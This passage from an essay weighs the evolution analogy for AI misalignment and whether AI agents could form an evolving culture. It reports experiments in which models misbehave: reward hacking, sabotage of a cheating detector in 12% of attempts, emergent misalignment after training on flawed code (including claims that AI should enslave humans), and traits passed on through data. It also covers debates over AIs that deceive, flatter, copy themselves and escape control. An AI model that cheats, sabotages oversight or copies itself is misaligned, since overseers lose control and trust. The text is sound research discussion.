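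Katja Grace argued in 2024 for an even broader measure, on which selection favours whatever continues to exist. Humans may do extremely well by that standard if they spread through the galaxy. However, survival helps with almost any goal, so people's desire to survive is little evidence that they acquired selection's measure as their own. The outcome Soares fears, such as an AI that survives for a billion years while pursuing goals nobody intended, would also do well by Grace's standard.

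Kaj Sotala raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection acts, not a target. The philosophical paper *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) takes a similar view. It examines four definitions of fitness, treats each as a measure of the intensity of selection, and concludes that the basic theory of evolution needs no mention of fitness. When soot blackened the trees in industrial England, for example, birds ate the pale peppered moths and dark ones spread. When the air became cleaner, pale moths spread again. Selection favoured first one colour and then the other, not a separate trait called fitness. On this view, selection favoured drives such as a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex, which people still have, so human drives are not a failed attempt to instil a single goal.

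One can reply that the changes in colour followed a constant pattern, since a moth that could turn dark on dark trees and pale on pale ones would have done well throughout. Sotala is still right that AI differs in an important way. Developers can choose one objective, such as winning at Go, and reward progress towards it from start to finish, whereas the traits that selection favours keep changing. His objection does not refute the weak conclusion, because drives that once reliably led to children no longer do.

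### Where culture belongs

The argument usually treats natural selection as a base optimiser and the human brain as a mesa-optimiser, terms that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. A base optimiser searches over systems, and a mesa-optimiser is a system produced by that search that also searches for ways to meet an objective. This scheme leaves out culture, although no one could have invented the contraceptive pill without knowledge passed on by others.

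Culture might just be something that brains produce. In that case, people made the pill for their own purposes, and their behaviour departed from fitness once they had the means. This view suits Soares's argument best. Byrnes adds that humans themselves created the conditions in which their drives stopped working as before. He imagines a designer who gave humans a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, and tested them in Africa 100,000 years ago. She could not have tested them on ice cream, video games or drugs that suppress appetite, because humans had not yet invented them. An AI that kept inventing things would likewise put itself in situations that its developers had never tested.

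Culture might instead be a second optimiser that acts on brains. A practice, such as having a small family, can spread because people copy it from those they admire, regardless of how it affects the number of children they have. Someone who would have been happy with four children may then have only one because her friends have one each. Her case would show that another process had changed what she did, not that selection had given her the wrong goals. The counterpart in AI would be a model that finished training with good goals and then picked up worse ones from other models or from its users. Better training might not prevent this, so developers would also have to control what the model learned afterwards.

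Kulveit accepts natural selection and brains as a reasonable example of a base optimiser and a mesa-optimiser, but says that brains and culture are not related in this way. No brain generates thousands of cultures and keeps the one that scores best. A culture exists in many brains at once, outlasts all of them, and influences what people want. We therefore can't treat culture as another optimiser that brains trained and then lost control of.

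He also remarks that selection kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours, which would suggest that culture causes the misalignment. But a new environment is enough to cause it, even in animals with little or no culture. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea. Near seaside towns, many of them crawl towards the street lights and die. Culture makes the problem much worse for humans because it keeps changing their environment faster than genes can respond.

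The turtle example suggests a third possibility, that culture is part of the environment in which a brain develops. A child learns from the people around her what to admire and what kind of life to hope for, as well as how to get what she wants. This weakens the analogy with a trained AI, because people raised in different cultures learned from different data.

### Old drives, new training

Pope bases an objection on this difference in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. He says the usual argument treats humans as if selection had trained them in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one. But people alive today started learning in a world with supermarkets and contraceptives, and they keep learning throughout life. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs of the same system. He argues that they turned out differently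 because they learned from different experiences, so the difference is not evidence that a model that has finished training will go wrong when it meets new inputs.

The objection is strong for values that people learn. Barnett and colleagues give the example that someone raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too. The objection is weaker for a sweet tooth, which babies have from birth. In Pope's comparison, genes supply the rewards from which a brain learns, and those rewards come from an older environment. Human history then illustrates a different mistake that AI developers can also make, which is to choose rewards that work well in one environment but have unwanted effects in another.

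People can also change within a single life. In Brazil, women had fewer children after soap operas reached their area. Some of these women were already adults at the time, so their environment changed while their genes and childhoods stayed the same. But they were still learning from what they watched, whereas a language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it.

Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that aims to automate work with AI, stress that natural selection can act only on the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. The human genome has about three billion bases, which can hold about six billion bits, and a brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons. That is more than 15,000 connections for every bit, so genes can't set each connection separately. Barnett and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is more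 like learning in a brain than like evolution, and that the goals a model ends up with should be much easier to predict.

However, finer control doesn't guarantee the right goal. In the earlier example, gradient descent could adjust every parameter of the chatbot and still produce the model that tells raters what they already believe, because that model gets the higher score.

### Understanding a goal before acquiring it

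Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have aimed their desires directly at it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thinks this is an important difference from AI. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start rewarding honest and helpful answers. He argues that this makes the concepts more likely to shape a model's goals, although a model could understand honesty without valuing it.

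Soares had already given a partial answer in 2022. He says that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at learning from human cues, but an enhanced chimpanzee would be no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger once it understood genetic fitness. Similarly, students who learn about genetic fitness don't start to pursue it. But they had their drives before they learned the concept, and nobody rewarded them for adopting fitness as a goal. Language models learn concepts first and receive rewards afterwards, so students are a poor guide to what a model would do.

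Selection could also have made human desires track genetic fitness more closely without giving people a concept of it. People can recognise a baby, so genes could have given them a much stronger desire to have many. But selection for this desire was weak until contraception separated sex from having children. AI developers can create situations that separate two goals during training. Langosco and colleagues found that their AI went for the coin far more reliably if they had moved it in just a few per cent of the training levels. This remedy works only where developers foresee how an AI could achieve one goal without the other, and an AI with many new abilities could find ways that nobody had thought of.

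Carlsmith also questions whether an AI's goals have to match ours exactly. Image classifiers make mistakes no human would make when someone alters a picture to fool them, but they are still reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, he thinks an AI with strange motives could be safe if it followed instructions and consistently refused to deceive people or seize power, even if we would not trust it to run the world. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from AI systems that are cleverer than we are.

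### Experiments on trained models

Some critics think researchers should now drop the comparison with evolution and study AI directly. Similarly, someone estimating a war's casualties would learn little from the average of past wars once she knew the size of the armies. Defenders reply that the argument never depended on evolution, which is only one example of a more general problem. A good training score does not show how a model achieved it or what it will do in other situations.

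Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that millions of people used AI every day, often in situations that its training had not covered, and rarely if ever caught it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a model's friendliness weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is slightly too favourable to AI, since we have long experience of people who bake for their coworkers and very little of highly capable AI systems.

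Experiments can supply more specific evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with code that had security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. But when the users in the training examples said they needed the flawed code for a computer security class, the trained model gave almost no misaligned answers.

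Later that year Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect using methods closer to what companies normally use. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though it still cheated on nearly every task.

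Both experiments support the weak conclusion, because the models acquired tendencies that nobody had rewarded. They also count against Barnett and colleagues' claim that training data make a model's later behaviour easy to predict, since few people would expect training on flawed code to lead a model to express opinions about enslaving humans.

The results don't closely resemble what happened in human evolution either. The same flawed code, or the same cheating, had very different effects depending on whether the model was given an innocent reason for it. A likely explanation is that the models had learned from human writing what sort of character does such things without permission, and came to behave like that character. If so, human concepts strongly affect how a model's goals generalise, as Carlsmith suggests, but they can make its behaviour worse as well as better.

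Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices. The experiments fit Barnett and colleagues' description better. This is only partly reassuring, because a powerful AI with human vices could do great harm.

In both experiments the researchers deliberately rewarded bad behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong. The experiments also don't show what a model far more capable than its supervisors would do. Soares wrote in 2022 that good answers to moral questions would tell us little about this, because he expects alignment to fail only after capabilities have generalised. This makes his prediction hard to test before it matters. He says he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without trouble, but he does not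 specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them.

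## Can AI systems form a culture that evolves?

Language models learn from text that people wrote for one another, so they already depend on human culture. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that we should think of the models as part of that culture, like writing, libraries or markets, and not as intelligent agents. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them needs to understand the whole economy. A language model similarly condenses vast amounts of text and lets people rearrange it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants and from the workers who rated the model's answers.

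Shalizi (2025), a statistician who co-wrote the article, adds that ideas can pass between minds only through something external, such as speech or a diagram, and that a cultural technology changes how this happens. Printing presses affect which ideas spread, but nobody would say they have a culture of their own. Farrell and colleagues put current models in the same class. People can observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and choose new goals, and without such innovation there would be nothing to imitate. The researchers accept that later systems might do these things too. In their 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to regard models as agents in the making.

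Whether AI systems can have an evolving culture doesn't depend on whether they are more like libraries or agents. Evolution requires only variation, heredity and differential success, which is why chain letters can evolve even though they are not agents. The library comparison fits a chatbot that answers one question, but it fits less well when a model works through a long task by itself, runs code that fails and leaves a note about what went wrong.

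### What could be copied

| What passes on | Where variants come from | What makes some spread |
|---|---|---|
| Text that later models train on | Different models, users and requests | People publish it, and developers keep it when they filter data |
| A model's parameters | Further training | Developers and users choose which models to copy |
| Instructions to a model | People and models reword them | Users copy instructions that seem to work |
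| Notes and messages | Agents write them as they work | Other agents read and reuse them |

In some of these cases people do the copying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who replace their own choice of model and instructions with those of more successful users, so instructions can spread without any model copying another. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that AI agents in ordinary use will meet all three conditions, since users and developers favour the agents that do their tasks best. The conditions are easy to meet, and corporations arguably meet them too, but Yudkowsky argued that corporations copy one another too loosely, over too few rounds, to build anything complex. Experiments can test whether AI systems do better.

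### Stories and donations

In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT stories that psychologists had used in experiments on people. The model summarised each story and then summarised its own summary. In five experiments it tended to keep the kinds of detail people keep, such as threats, bad news, social information and gender stereotypes. The following year Jérémy Perez and colleagues let groups of models exchange stories. Vallinder and Hughes report that these stories changed in bursts and became more alike in groups with more connections between the models.

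Neither experiment favoured some stories over others, so the changes came from how the models rewrote them. This is attraction, as in the retellings of *Little Red Riding Hood*. Companies have since replaced the models, so the details may not hold for current ones.

Vallinder and Hughes did include selection. In their experiment, 12 agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. If an agent gives away 5 of its 10 units, it has 5 left and its partner has 20, so the pair's total rises from 20 to 25. Giving makes the group richer but the giver poorer. No two agents meet twice, but each donor learns how its partner has treated others. The six richest agents go on to the next generation, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

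Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over time and developed elaborate rules for punishing agents that gave too little. Groups of GPT-4o agents became less trusting. Groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents scored in between and showed little sign of cumulative change. Groups that used the same model also turned out differently, depending on the strategies they happened to start with.

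It is hard to say how much of this was selection. The surviving agents were those that finished richer than the rest of their group, which by itself favours giving a little less than everyone else. The agents were also told to finish with as many units as possible and that only the best half would survive, so a new agent could have worked out a better strategy instead of inheriting it. The experiment had no comparison group in which survival was random.

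### Selection on instructions

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and supplied the missing comparison. Each population had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, they had to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers, and they earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units. In another, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or fragment of a word) they wrote. Agents started with 1,000 units. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

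An agent therefore had to get 80% of its answers right to break even in the first market, and could use at most 100 tokens per answer in the second. The researchers did not give these thresholds to the agents or to the model that reworded the prompts. In a third version, they removed two agents at random each round and copied prompts at random. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
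|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for length | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random survival | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When longer answers cost money, the agents evolved prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". The model gets long multiplications right more often when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also made them less accurate, although nothing rewarded mistakes. In eight of the ten runs, all the final prompts descended from one original prompt, which never happened when survival was random.

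Accuracy also seemed to rise when survival was random, though with only ten runs this could be chance. The rise may have occurred because models tend to make instructions more thorough when they reword them, in which case rewording may also explain some of the improvement in the first market. Subtracting one rise from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of selection, because random survival replaced two agents a round and the first market replaced only 0.74, so instructions were reworded less often there. The fall in accuracy in the second market is clearer evidence of selection, because it is the opposite of the change seen under random survival.

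Selection can thus adapt instructions to a goal that no agent knows about. But the researchers arranged the bankruptcies and the copying, and selection produced careful answers in one market and hasty ones in the other, which anyone could have got with a one-sentence instruction. The experiment does not show that selection among prompts can build something nobody could have written directly.

### Passing on what others invented

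Some newer experiments come closer to this. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), populations of neural networks developed shared conventions without any training on human language. *GlossoGen* (2026) studied groups of language models that invented their own languages. The languages varied, and new agents could learn some of them, even agents that could not have invented one alone. The bumblebees that learned to open a two-step box from trained demonstrators did something similar, but their technique came from humans, while the languages came from other agents. *GlossoGen* concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. For culture to accumulate, later agents would also have to improve a language and pass on the improvements, generation after generation. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world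 designed to allow this, in which agents die but the things they make remain for others to use.

Outside such simulations, METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation had exchanged messages on a large scale. That could be communication without cultural evolution. If one agent posts the location of a file and a hundred others open it, they have only shared a fact. The exchange would count as transmission if agents adopted one another's methods and passed them on, and as selection if they passed on successful methods more often than unsuccessful ones. Counting messages can't show whether this happened, so researchers would have to trace particular methods from agent to agent, including the unsuccessful ones. Whatever the agents learned would disappear when the evaluation ended unless someone saved the messages or trained a later model on them.

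### Training on the output of other models

A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that the text doesn't seem to contain. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. They repeated the experiment with a model that had become misaligned through training on flawed code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time.

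The effect usually disappeared if the two models had started from different parameters. Training a model to imitate another with nearly the same parameters, on any task, probably also moves its parameters slightly towards the other's, which transfers unrelated traits. Such a trait is more like a gene than a tradition, because it passes within a family of models and seldom outside it. Developers often train new models on the output of older relatives, so they can't rely on reading the data to keep a bad trait out. But the experiment showed only inheritance, not selection, because each "teacher" had one kind of student and nothing competed.

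Copying can also destroy variety. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this degradation "model collapse". It was much milder when a tenth of the training text in each generation came from the original articles.

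Random drift accounts for part of the loss. Suppose each model produces expressions as often as they occur in its training data, and the next model learns from 1,000 of its sentences. An expression that occurs in one sentence in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from that sample, in which case later models can't learn it. Models also make errors, which the next generation learns as if they were facts. Some researchers now treat this process as cultural transmission, as the title of *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) indicates.

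Shumailov's model was tiny by current standards, and developers don't normally throw away human writing. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that errors stayed within limits if each generation's output was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Selection can also help, since developers can discard bad output before training on it. Model collapse therefore strongly suggests that copying alone doesn't improve AI-written text, but it is weak evidence that future models will get worse.

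### Breeding or running wild

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection among AI systems has begun and will favour selfish ones. Models vary, new models inherit features from old ones, and companies keep those that compete best. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI to beat their rivals. He thinks the most effective agents will tend to deceive, seek power and have few moral constraints.

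In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Most breeds are friendlier than wolves because people decide which dogs breed and have seldom chosen those that bite. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) adds that companies hurry to change chatbots that behave badly, such as those that encourage suicide. Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to kill, but the danger would then come from what the breeders wanted.

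Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that competition might force developers to neglect safety. They argue that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They admit that AI has more uses than aircraft and is harder to understand. Plane crashes are also obvious, whereas customers may not notice when an assistant flatters them or leaves out bad news. They could therefore keep choosing that assistant, as the potter's customers chose the shiny lead glaze.

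Breeding also has unwanted effects. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces did not want the breathing trouble that came with them, and nobody in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market wanted wrong answers. Human control of reproduction is therefore good evidence that AI systems won't become selfish in the way wild animals are, but weaker evidence that they will have only the traits people want.

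*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. The three researchers worry more about breeder scenarios than Boudry does. Breeding cows for milk did not make them harder to control. But according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the researchers expect developers to select AI for intelligence, which will make it better at deceiving people and escaping their control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while AI agents now have tools they could use to copy files and change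 programs.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and may miss rare disasters. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but ten million tasks of ordinary use will produce about 100 failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and knew nothing about genes. However, breeders did not release many copies of the same animal at once, as developers do with a model.

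Both sides agree that it is dangerous for AI systems to copy themselves without supervision. Suppose each clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a rare variant that is harder to detect. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies then grows tenfold with each clean-up. If the survivors multiply again in between, a variant that began as one copy in 10,000 makes up half the population after four clean-ups. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Boudry expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe.

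Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes by breaking into other computers, but accept that this ability did not evolve. For selection to take over, the copies would also need heritable differences that affected their survival. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore want regulators to assess how close an AI system is to being able to evolve, as well as what it can do.

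### Human culture under the influence of AI

AI could also change culture without copying itself or becoming selfish. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has broadly served human needs because it depended on people to create it and pass it on. Customs that ruined their followers tended to lose those followers. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss a growing share of what people read, ideas could spread because they suit those systems, whether or not they help people.

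The model of preferences for fishing hooks shows how this might happen. Suppose a health claim has an accurate version and a dramatic one. People who meet both versions are 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the accurate one than to the dramatic one, while AI systems are 20 points more likely to switch to the dramatic one. If people make 90% of the decisions about what to pass on, *B* is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.07, and the accurate version spreads. Once AI systems make more than a third of the decisions, *B* is negative and the dramatic version spreads, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

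These numbers are invented, and little is known about how the preferences of people and current models differ. In Acerbi and Stubbersfield's experiments, ChatGPT favoured much the same details as people do, so AI might strengthen existing tastes instead of replacing them. But Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported in 2024 that speakers in academic videos used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. This change does little harm, but it suggests that people pick up habits from models as they do from one another.

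Farrell and colleagues think that large models may make culture more uniform, because the models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data. They also suggest that people could build models with different perspectives and have them debate. Print and markets had harmful effects too, and people responded with editors, peer review, libel laws and deposit insurance. But editors and reviewers have to read what they judge, and AI systems can already write far more than people can read.
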